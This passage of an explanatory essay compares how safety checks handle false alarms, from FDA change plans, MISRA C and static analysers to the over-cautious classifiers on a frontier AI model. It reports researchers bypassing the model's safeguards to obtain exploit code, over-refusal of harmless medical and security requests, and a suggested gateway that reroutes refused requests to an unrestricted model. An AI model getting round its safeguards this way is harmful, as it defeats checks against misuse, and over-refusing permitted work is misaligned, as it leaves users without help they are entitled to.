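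The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the methods of retraining and the results a new version must achieve
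- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The manufacturer can then release any change that fits the plan without a new submission. The 2019 paper describes a hypothetical program that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of collapse. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. If a retrained version missed more emergencies, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. Using the program for a new medical purpose would require a new submission.

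The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. By January 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them without such a plan. A plan takes extra work at the start, so it mainly helps manufacturers who expect to make several updates and can predict them. It does little for a manufacturer who discovers an unexpected fault, the situation FedRAMP's update streams deal with best.

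### MISRA C and its deviations

MISRA C restricts how programmers may use C, a language that makes dangerous mistakes easy. A group from the British motor industry first published the rules in 1998, and developers of other safety-critical products now use them too. The group doesn't certify programs; a customer typically requires compliance in a contract, and the supplier provides analyser reports as evidence.

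The standard marks each rule as decidable or undecidable. A tool can easily enforce the advice not to use the "goto" instruction by searching for the word. But no tool can always determine whether a program reads a variable before setting it. Suppose a program sets x only if the driver has pressed a button, and later reads x only if the driver has pressed that button. The program is correct, but an analyser that merges the pressed and unpressed cases will falsely warn that x might be unset.

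A supplier that needs to break a rule can ask for a deviation, a documented and approved exception. *MISRA Compliance:2020*, the group's compliance guide, divides the rules into three categories.

| Category | When developers may break the rule |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only with an approved deviation |
| Advisory | When following it isn't reasonably practical, without a formal deviation |

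A deviation record lists the rule, the code that breaks it, the reason, a risk assessment and who approved the deviation. Acceptable reasons include improving the code, accessing hardware and using code that someone else wrote.

A false alarm isn't a violation, so it doesn't need a deviation. This matters for the rule about unset variables, which is mandatory and undecidable. If a false alarm counted as a violation, a supplier could never get a correct program accepted once the analyser had flagged it. But someone still has to investigate the warning and convince the customer that it is wrong, and changing the code is often quicker.

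### When compliance adds faults

The simplest change in the example is to set x to 0 at the start of the program. The analyser will then accept the program, which will behave as before. But if another programmer later adds a way to read x without pressing the button, the program will use 0 and the analyser will no longer give a warning.

Some changes made to satisfy analysis tools or certification rules weaken security immediately. In 2006, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian removed two lines from OpenSSL because analysis tools had flagged them for using uninitialized memory. One of the lines also supplied randomness for generating secret keys. For almost two years, Debian's version could produce only about 32,000 different keys of any given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026),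 an unsigned article, describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, that was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests FIPS 140 requires.

In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen studied how often coding rules prevent faults. They compared violations of MISRA C:2004 in an industrial project with the lines of code that its developers had changed to fix faults. The project violated 72 rules.

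For nine of these rules, violations predicted the location of faults significantly better than chance, and between 24% and 100% of the violations, depending on the rule, were on lines related to a fault. For 29 other rules, no violations were on such lines. Across the project, more violations were associated with fewer faults. Boogerd and Moonen concluded that following the whole standard might have made the software less reliable, because every change to a program has some chance of introducing a fault.

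Editing code to remove violations reduces the number of faults only if the share of violations that are real faults is higher than the chance that an edit adds a fault. Suppose an analyser reports 1,000 violations, 20 of which are real faults, and each edit has a 3% chance of adding a fault. Fixing every violation removes 20 faults and adds about 30. If the developers fix only 50 violations, from rules where 24% of violations are real faults, they remove 12 faults and add one or two.

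The study covers only one project, and with 72 rules and a 5% significance level, three or four rules would probably have passed the test by chance. Its data also can't include the faults that programmers avoided because they knew the rules. The results are better evidence against editing old, working code than against following MISRA C from the start. They also suggest that a customer should choose which rules to enforce instead of demanding all of them.

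### Who pays, who can object and what gets recorded

The three regimes differ in how they deal with a false alarm.

| | FIPS 140 | FDA device review | MISRA C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a false alarm | Vendors, through testing and fees; users, through delay or old software | Manufacturers, through new submissions; patients, through delay | Suppliers, through investigation, edits or paperwork |
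| Appeal | Laboratories can answer NIST's comments, but a changed module still needs validation | Manufacturers can ask a more senior official to review a decision | Suppliers can ask for a deviation, except from mandatory rules |
| Record of exceptions | FedRAMP requires one for cloud services | Manufacturers document the changes they make under a plan | Every deviation from a required rule has a record |
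| Speed of revision | NIST began to accept modules under the current version in 2020 and stopped accepting the old certificates for new systems in 2026 | The FDA took over five years to get from a discussion paper to final guidance | The group has published new editions at intervals of two to eleven years |

MISRA C offers the quickest remedy, because the people who know the code can handle an exception without waiting for a government office. However, an approver who works for the supplier may care more about the delivery date than about the risk. NIST's reviewers have no stake in the delivery date, but they can take months to decide.

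Rules can change much faster than the table suggests if they are separate from the technical standard. FedRAMP published a draft of its module policy in August 2024, approved it five months later, replaced it in June 2026 and added its note on new algorithms that October. None of this required a new version of FIPS 140. The FDA likewise allowed models to change while still reviewing new devices.

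### The case for strictness

Regulators have good reasons to insist on checking changes, because even a small change can make software dangerous when it worked well before. In the 1980s, the maker of a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 reused code from an earlier model but left out some of the hardware that had kept software errors in that model from hurting anyone. The new machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The manufacturer could have pointed to years of use without such accidents, just as a vendor today might argue that a familiar module doesn't need another test.

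The Debian case also supports retesting. The developer meant to remove a harmless warning and had no reason to expect that the change would ruin the keys. A laboratory might have missed the problem, since each key looked normal on its own. But a rule that let developers decide which changes were harmless would have exempted this one from retesting.

Exceptions can also become routine. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches in response, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. NASA had kept records of the waivers, but the commission that investigated the accident found that the senior managers responsible for the launch didn't know about them or the restriction.

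FedRAMP's six-month rule reduces this danger for encryption, though probably by less than it seems. The rule sets a deadline for submitting a new version to NIST, not for getting it validated. If validation takes about as long as it did in early 2026, the certificate will arrive roughly a year and a half after the release. A cloud provider whose vendor releases a major version every year could therefore comply with the rule and never run a validated version.

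## Making the check reject fewer safe systems

Deviations and faster reviews help developers cope with false alarms, but the people who run a check can also change it to raise fewer. A good change removes false alarms without making the check accept more unsafe systems. The simplest change, making the check more lenient overall, would let more unsafe systems through.

| Method | How it removes false alarms | Does it add misses? |
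|---|---|---|
| Refine the analysis | Specialists make the verifier more precise for one kind of program | No, unless they introduce a bug |
| Give up soundness | The tool ignores code that is hard to analyse | Yes |
| Filter the warnings | A second tool, often a language model, discards warnings that look false | Usually |
| Check at run time | The program stops if it is about to break a rule | No, if a running program can enforce the rule |
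| Accept proofs | The developer supplies a proof and a small program checks it | No, if the checker is correct |

### Refining the analysis for one kind of program

Astrée, which a team in Paris began building in 2001, is a sound analyser that checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 basic operations.

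The designers of the static analyser Astrée aimed for far fewer false alarms by concentrating on control software that repeatedly reads the sensors, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes how they started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that any alarms the analyser raised were false. For each alarm they examined, they traced the calculation back to where the analyser had lost information, then changed the analyser to keep it.

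Some of these changes made widening less drastic. Others added new kinds of description, such as octagons, which record limits on the sum and difference of two variables. An octagon would prevent the earlier false alarm about n − m, where m equals n. Tracking every pair among thousands of variables would take too long, so Astrée tracks pairs only within small groups of variables that the program uses together.

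A single change to the analyzer often removed dozens or hundreds of false alarms, because the same pattern recurred throughout the program. On the main program, which had 132,000 lines, the number of false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms.

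Airbus's engineers later did much of this tuning themselves. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe their work on another control program, which has about 200,000 lines.

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After Astrée's makers added an option to widen ranges less often | 327 |
| After the engineers marked code where Astrée should analyse each case separately | 11 |
| End of the process | 0 |

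At least one of the last 11 alarms was correct. The program checked that two hardware readings were at least 25, then read both again and divided by their sum, although the readings could have changed in between. An engineer could easily have overlooked this alarm among 467.

Refinement doesn't make Astrée miss more errors, because each new description still covers every real behaviour. But the engineers gave Astrée some assumptions that it didn't prove, such as the range of each sensor reading. If one of those ranges were wrong, Astrée could miss an error.

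The main drawback is that the result applies to few programs. Astrée doesn't handle recursion or programs that request memory as they run, and *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that it can't analyse most C programs both precisely and efficiently. Delmas and Souyris add that any change to a program can bring back too many false alarms for users to remove by tuning. The supplier then has to adapt the analyser, and the customer has to reveal details of its software. This is easier for an aircraft manufacturer than for a company that changes its program every day.

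Developers whose programs belong to the supported family benefit greatly, though. Blanchet and colleagues couldn't ask for any changes to the software, so they adapted the analyser to it, whereas eBPF developers usually have to change their programs to get them past the verifier.

### How a growing verifier can lose soundness

Linux developers have also refined the eBPF verifier, but for a much wider range of programs. Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK* that the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines by kernel version 6.11, 11 times its original length. Some of the new code, including 595 lines from 2023 for a new kind of loop, lets the verifier accept more programs. Other additions close security holes. Any addition can contain a bug that makes the verifier accept unsafe programs.

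Path-skipping helps large safe programs stay within the verifier's limits, but a serious bug in it, CVE-2023-2163, let the verifier accept unsafe programs. The verifier sometimes failed to record that one register's value depended on another's. It could then treat a dangerous path as one it had already checked, and an attacker could use this to read and change kernel memory.

Huang and colleagues count more than 100 memory-related bugs found in the eBPF subsystem in 2024, triggered by programs that had passed the verifier. Some of the faults were in kernel functions that extensions call rather than in the verifier, and more intensive testing probably explains part of the recent increase. Still, an attacker needs only one mistake in the verifier, and every refinement gives its developers another chance to make one.

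### Giving up soundness on purpose

In 2015, ten researchers including Ben Livshits, Manu Sridharan and Yannis Smaragdakis published a short manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*. They observed that practically every analyser for large, realistic programs ignores some language features. They called an analyser "soundy" if it handles most features soundly but deliberately leaves out a few.

For example, a Java program can read the name of a piece of code from a file and run that code. A fully sound analyser that can't predict the name has to allow for almost any behaviour, so it may raise alarms throughout the program. A soundy analyser might consider only the code it can identify. It raises far fewer false alarms but misses any error the unidentified code causes.

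The manifesto asks researchers to say openly which features their tools ignore. This also helps customers. A customer who knows that an analyser ignores code chosen by name can ban that feature, and the analyser may then be sound for the programs that remain.

Commercial bug finders such as Coverity give up much more soundness, which makes them easier to use but means they miss more errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that static analysers miss many real bugs.

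A checker that gives up soundness can still raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which leading open-source tools searched for one kind of memory error in large programs such as the Linux kernel, and more than 95% of their alarms were false.

An unsound tool can still be the better choice for giving advice, but it is less suitable for deciding what a company may release, because a system it accepts may still be unsafe.

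### Sorting and filtering warnings

Another approach leaves the analyser alone and processes its warnings afterwards. Muske and Serebrenik, in *Survey of Approaches for Handling Static Analysis Alarms*, reviewed 79 studies of such methods in 2016. The methods differ greatly in how safe they are:

- **Ranking** puts the most suspicious warnings at the top. It hides nothing, but developers still have to read the whole list if they want a proof.
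- **Sound grouping** finds warnings that depend on each other, so that if the leading warning in a group is false, the others must be false too. Developers can then dismiss a whole group after one inspection without missing a bug.
- **Pruning** hides warnings that look unimportant or false, often on the basis of past warnings. It saves the most reading, but some of the hidden warnings may be real.

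Many recent filters use language models to decide which warnings to hide. Du and colleagues tested several on 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, 328 of them false and 105 real. The most accurate, LLM4PFA, gives the model information from static analysis about which paths through the program are possible.

| Method | Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | GPT-4o | 45% | 34% |
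| Request for step-by-step reasoning | Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 6% |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

Tencent's staff spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, so all 433 would take them roughly 70 to 140 hours. The most expensive method cost $0.12 per warning, or about $52 for all 433.

In another test, reported in *Sifting the Noise* (2026), Xiong and Zhang gave AI agents access to the code and let them investigate each warning over several steps. On a standard set of small Java programs, at least one of four analysers had flagged over 92% of the harmless cases. The best agent cut this to 6.3%. But Xiong and Zhang warn that aggressive filtering can hide real vulnerabilities.

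A filter that removes some warnings about real bugs can still help developers find more of those bugs. In the earlier comparison, developers saw on average three of the 10 real bugs that a sound analyser reported, because it also raised 90 false alarms. Filtering those warnings using LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would leave about nine real bugs and five false alarms. If developers inspected 80% of the remaining warnings, they would see about seven real bugs. But an empty list of warnings would no longer prove that the program was safe.

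*QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps every warning in a batch if the language model fails to respond or returns a garbled answer. This prevents these failures from hiding bugs, but it doesn't help when the model gives a clear answer that is wrong.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that dismissing a warning is much harder than confirming one, because it requires ruling out every way to trigger the error rather than finding just one.

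One example is an error in an Android audio driver that both a language model and human reviewers had missed. The program checks that a number is at most 16, then uses it to limit how many items it writes to a list with 16 places. But the number is a 64-bit integer that can be negative, and the program later keeps only its lowest 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and then becomes 17, so the program writes past the end of the list.

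Li and colleagues therefore built EVIDENT, a filter that relies on a sound analyser, rather than the language model, to decide whether a warning is false. The model writes a small test program that contains the relevant code and sets up the conditions it needs. The analyser can examine this program much more precisely than the whole kernel. EVIDENT hides the warning only if the analyser proves that the error can't occur in the test program.

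The model could still hide a bug by making the test program too restrictive, for instance by assuming that the number in the audio driver is never negative. EVIDENT therefore requires relevant numerical inputs to cover every value their type allows. It also checks that the analysis can reach the suspicious line and doesn't skip earlier steps.

The team tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real. With four language models, it removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and lost none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, the filters removed more false alarms but lost 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. EVIDENT cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes per warning.

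These results are encouraging but don't establish that EVIDENT is sound. Its checks don't prove that the small program preserves every way of triggering the error. A filter that loses 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of losing none in a sample of 40.

### Checking at run time

A verifier that can't prove a program safe in advance can sometimes make it safe by adding a check that runs with the program. For instance, the range-based verifier could have accepted the program that divides 60 by k after inserting an instruction to stop it if k is 0. The instruction would never stop this program, which is safe, but would stop a faulty one before it divided by 0.

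Rex, Jia and colleagues' alternative to the eBPF verifier, combines such checks with a safe programming language. Developers write extensions in Rust without any unsafe blocks, so the compiler rules out many memory errors. Rex handles the properties that are hard to prove in advance as follows:

- If a program tries to read past the end of a list, Rex stops it.
- A timer interrupts programs that run for too long, so the verifier's limit on instructions is unnecessary.
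- If a program's functions call themselves, or call code that the compiler can't identify, Rex checks before each call that enough stack memory is left.
- When Rex stops a program, it releases any locks the program holds and removes the program from the kernel.

These checks take little time, as the speed of the rewritten BMC showed. In a test designed to expose the overhead, acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF.

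The main drawback of Rex is that the kernel's safety depends on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier. A bug in the compiler could let an unsafe extension through. Jia and colleagues expect small, simple extensions to stay with eBPF and intend Rex for large ones.

ePass, which Ryan Huang described in 2025, keeps the verifier and adds run-time checks to programs before they run. It translates an extension into a form that is easier to modify, inserts the checks, translates the result back and sends it through the verifier again. One of these checks counts instructions and stops the program if it exceeds a limit, so the verifier doesn't have to assume the worst about every loop.

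Huang's team collected 23 safe programs that the verifier had rejected, and 21 of them loaded with ePass, which is still a prototype. The inserted checks slowed network programs by less than 2% on average. ePass can also reduce misses, because some of its checks catch errors that the verifier does not, such as reading memory that the program has never written to. The team found 14 known vulnerabilities of kinds that ePass's checks can address.

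Such checks may be necessary for few operations. Huang and colleagues found that 1.6% to 3.7% of the memory operations in public eBPF programs could not be fully proven safe.

Run-time checks suit eBPF because stopping an extension usually does less harm than letting it corrupt the kernel. Stopping flight-control software could itself cause an accident, and Blanchet and colleagues ruled out run-time checks for safety-critical systems. Some properties also can't be checked by observing a single run. For example, an image classifier's answer to one picture doesn't show how it would have answered a slightly different one.

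### Letting the developer supply a proof

A verifier that searches for its own proof has to stop at some point, even if it hasn't found one. But checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a developer can do the search and submit the proof with the program. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, known as proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

The proof for the division program is short. If n is 5 or more, then k = n − 4 is at least 1. Otherwise n is at most 4, so k = n − 6 is at most −2. Therefore k is never 0. A checker that can handle basic arithmetic can confirm each step without being able to find the proof itself, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the program.

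Necula and Lee demonstrated their method in 1996 on programs that filter network traffic inside an operating-system kernel, which is what BPF, the ancestor of eBPF, was designed to do. The kernel took one to three milliseconds to check each proof, and the programs then ran without run-time checks. Hao Sun's 2025 proposal for Linux applies a similar idea to eBPF. When the verifier lacks a fact it needs, software outside the kernel looks for a proof, and the kernel only has to check it.

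This method removes false alarms without adding misses, as long as the checker is correct. The checker can also be much simpler than a verifier that has to find proofs, so people can examine it more thoroughly. The proof search can be complicated and unreliable, since the checker will reject a bad proof. Proof checkers can have bugs, as the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean showed, but users can reduce this risk by running the same proof through a second, independent checker.

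### What cheap proofs do to incentives

Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software. In 2009, researchers finished proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the necessary tools, for only about 8,700 lines of C.

AI has made proofs far easier to produce. By 2026, AI models could write long Lean proofs in research mathematics, and in the zlib case described earlier, ten agents produced a working program and the proofs about it. A developer whose safe program fails an automatic check may soon find it easier to have an AI model prove the program safe than to redesign it.

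In the approval model, suppose that approval is worth 10, a safe design costs 3 more than an unsafe one, and a sound verifier rejects 80% of safe systems. A safe design then brings in only 2 on average, less than its extra cost, so the developer doesn't build it. Now suppose that after a rejection the developer can win approval by submitting a proof that costs 4 to produce. A rejected safe system then brings in 6 instead of nothing, and the average rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which is more than the extra cost. Building safely is profitable as long as the proof costs less than 8.75.

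The option of supplying a proof doesn't help the developer of an unsafe system, because no valid proof exists. An AI agent can try a million proofs without making a sound checker less reliable, although it might find a bug in an unsound one.

An automatic verifier may reject a safe system just because its own search ended without an answer. A verifier that accepts proofs rejects a safe system only because nobody has supplied a proof that it is safe. The developer can keep looking for a proof, pay someone else to look, or wait for better AI models. A failed search may also reveal a real fault in the system.

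Some false alarms will remain because a proof of safety may exist but be too long to write down or check. For the neural networks built from logic puzzles, proving that a network can never produce a certain output can amount to proving that a puzzle has no solution, and nobody has shown that such proofs can always be short. Developers may also have to repair a proof whenever they change the program, although AI can do much of this work too.

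Proofs could also replace some run-time checks. Jia and colleagues suggest that Rex could use Verus, a tool for writing Rust programs and proofs together, to rule out some errors in advance. They expect fully automatic verification to bring back the old problem of a verifier rejecting correct Rust programs. With Verus, developers would state the facts the verifier can't work out itself, in the language they already use.

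Making proofs easier to produce doesn't close the specification gap. It may make the gap more harmful, because an AI model that can't prove the intended property might prove a weaker one with a similar name. The organisation that relies on the check should therefore write the specification, as the kernel's owner does in proof-carrying code, and let the developer supply only the program and the proof.

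Making the check reject fewer safe systems is easiest when one specification covers many programs. Every eBPF extension must meet the same rules about memory, locks and stopping, so kernel developers can write these rules once and improve them over time. A data compression program needs its own specification, but its main requirement, that decompression restores the original data, can be stated in one sentence. Many of the things people want from an AI system do not yet have a specification precise enough to prove that a system meets it.

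## Cautious safeguards on a frontier model: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards on its AI model Claude Fable 5 cautious enough that they block many harmless requests. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They are conservative but not sound, since some dangerous requests can get past them, and they judge requests rather than the model itself. A false alarm here is a harmless request that a classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that Fable 5 answers.

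Proof can't replace this kind of check, because the same question may come from a security engineer or a thief. The case shows how a developer, a government and users behave when they all know that a check raises false alarms.

### The launch and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave a small group of security organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. These fallbacks, as Anthropic calls them, happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology.

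Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company designed its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and Anthropic can choose between two settings of the same classifier.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
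|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Dangerous requests answered | 10 | 1 |

Over 98% of the blocked requests are harmless under either setting, because dangerous requests are rare. The wide margin prevents nine misses and causes 25,000 more false alarms, or about 2,800 for each miss prevented. That is a good trade if the miss would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if it would have explained a well-known software flaw.

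A fallback also does less harm than a refusal, though this depends on the field. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 scored about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while an earlier Mythos model scored close to 10. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so a security professional could be blocked twice.

Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The estimate seems fair, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Programmers got a better model in the meantime, and most biologists were no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, because they could already use Opus 4.8. But biologists had reason to feel misled, because the launch advertised the model's scientific ability. Silicon Canals complained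 that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without falling back. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

One safeguard, on requests about developing frontier AI models, was invisible to users at first. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. An invisible one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms, but users can't object to it because they can't see it. Anthropic apologised two days after the launch and promised to make these fallbacks visible.

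### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this, so could foreign adversaries. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

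Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Whether this counts as a miss depends on which property is being checked. The classifiers failed to block something they were meant to block, but by Anthropic's account the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its comparison with weaker models is a good argument for it.

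The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

These events gave Anthropic a strong reason to prefer false alarms. One borderline bypass led to its best public model being offline for 19 days, while many false alarms had led mainly to complaints. A developer in that position will probably choose a wider safety margin than the danger alone justifies.

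### Narrowing the biology safeguards

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then wrote new training examples based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

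Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic blocks these subjects because the same work can be used for good or harm. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

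Many of the researchers blocked under this policy are harmless, but the classifier is applying its rules correctly. A more precise classifier wouldn't help them, just as a more precise analyser wouldn't have fixed the badly written Java rule described earlier. To unblock them, Anthropic would have to change the rules or find out who is asking.

### How often harmless questions fell back

Before the August update, outside researchers measured how often the safeguards raised false alarms on medical questions. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. The classifiers sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the fallback model and cut off another 21 answers partway through. A half-finished medical answer may be worse than none, since the missing part could contain an important warning.

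| Type of question | Share sent to fallback |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 89% |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 68% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 26% |
| Diagnosis or treatment, any field | 2% |

Some of the groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The classifiers seem to have reacted partly to vocabulary, since they flagged 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer". Fable 5 answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the same question about low blood pressure went to the fallback model.

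The 48.6% is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which covers whole sessions and every kind of use. If one session in 20 concerned health and half of those fell back, health would add only 2.5 percentage points to the average. The average can therefore be low even when a check blocks half of what one group asks.

Adiniaev and colleagues used the first 500 questions, alphabetically, from a longer list, but adjusting for the full list's mix of questions barely changed the result. They didn't have anyone judge whether each question was harmless, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 90% of the questions Fable 5 had rerouted, which suggests that few were obviously dangerous.

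Harder medical questions also triggered the classifiers. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Fable 5 refused 17% of questions from a medical licensing exam and 99.4% of cases in a rare-disease diagnosis test. When they reworded the 1,115 refused cases in more neutral language, the model still refused 1,011. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases.

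### Testing a model behind a classifier

The classifiers also made it hard for outsiders to measure what Fable 5 could do. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests automatically fell back to Opus 4.8. Through the API, which programmers and most evaluators use, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the customer had turned the fallback on. Okonkwo and colleagues found no fallback in any of 1,945 refusals and considered this inconsistent with Anthropic's announcement, but the API setting probably explains the discrepancy.

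An evaluator can therefore count refusals as failures, leave them out or let Opus 4.8 answer, and the choice can greatly change the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the newsletter The Batch, reports how Fable 5 did on a set of graduate-level science questions given by the testing company Vals AI. The model scored 93% and ranked second with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the same choice changed the score by only 0.2 points.

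Leaving out refusals can mislead if the refused questions are unusually hard or easy. On the licensing exam, leaving them out raised Fable 5's score from 79.7% to 96.6%, slightly above the other models' scores on the full exam. But of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. The refused questions were therefore mostly easy, so leaving them out probably didn't overstate Fable 5's accuracy.

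Other evaluators ran into different obstacles:

- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers interrupted about 35% of tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so the evaluators had to search for it.
- ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private test. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its questions.
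- *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a test of inferring rules from examples. The classifier on Opus 5 blocked all 27 queries in a trial run, so the researchers couldn't test that model at all.

A score that includes the safeguards is right for customers, because they can't buy the model without them. But measuring how dangerous the underlying model would be if the safeguards failed requires a score without them. Outsiders couldn't produce one in these subjects, so they had to rely on Anthropic and the few partners it had given access.

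### Defenders who went elsewhere

False alarms in cybersecurity affect defenders because they work with the same material as attackers. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers. The models that blocked the requests were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

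Hugging Face added that this wasn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Luta Security was more critical, arguing that such safeguards make dangerous bugs harder for defenders to find and so leave them in place.

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described the problem as a "safety penalty" that affects defenders but not attackers. It advised security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. One suggestion was a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to an unrestricted model the team controls.

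Such a gateway would remove the false alarms for that team, but Anthropic would no longer see the most sensitive requests. Cisco Talos also argued that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If it is right, attackers can use those models too, and blocking requests to Fable 5 prevents less harm than it seems to. The safeguards are most valuable for tasks beyond the ability of unrestricted models.

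There seem to be no published figures on how many users switched models because of the safeguards, and Cisco Talos published no refusal rates of its own. The evidence of switching consists of individual cases such as Hugging Face's. A security professional at Suzu Labs told SC Media that they still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. People who switch are more likely to talk about it than people who put up with an occasional fallback, so these cases can't show how common switching was.

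### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer less restricted models to people whose identity and work they have checked. This can spare these users false alarms without loosening the classifiers for everyone. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send a certain suspicious request is an attacker, but only one in 100,000 verified users who send it is. Allowing the request only for verified users then carries a hundredth of the risk per request that allowing it for everyone would. Like a MISRA deviation, this is an approved exception, but it applies to a person or organisation instead of a piece of code.

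Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Identity check, description of the work, security controls |
| Red Team | Organisations only | The same kinds of check, with stricter requirements |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | An in-depth review together with the US government |

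Members can use models with less restrictive classifiers, including Mythos 5.1, on their own organisation's code and systems. They must apply separately to do security work for customers. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access. It may turn down applicants it can't identify, those in countries where it fears someone could divert the technology, and those who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

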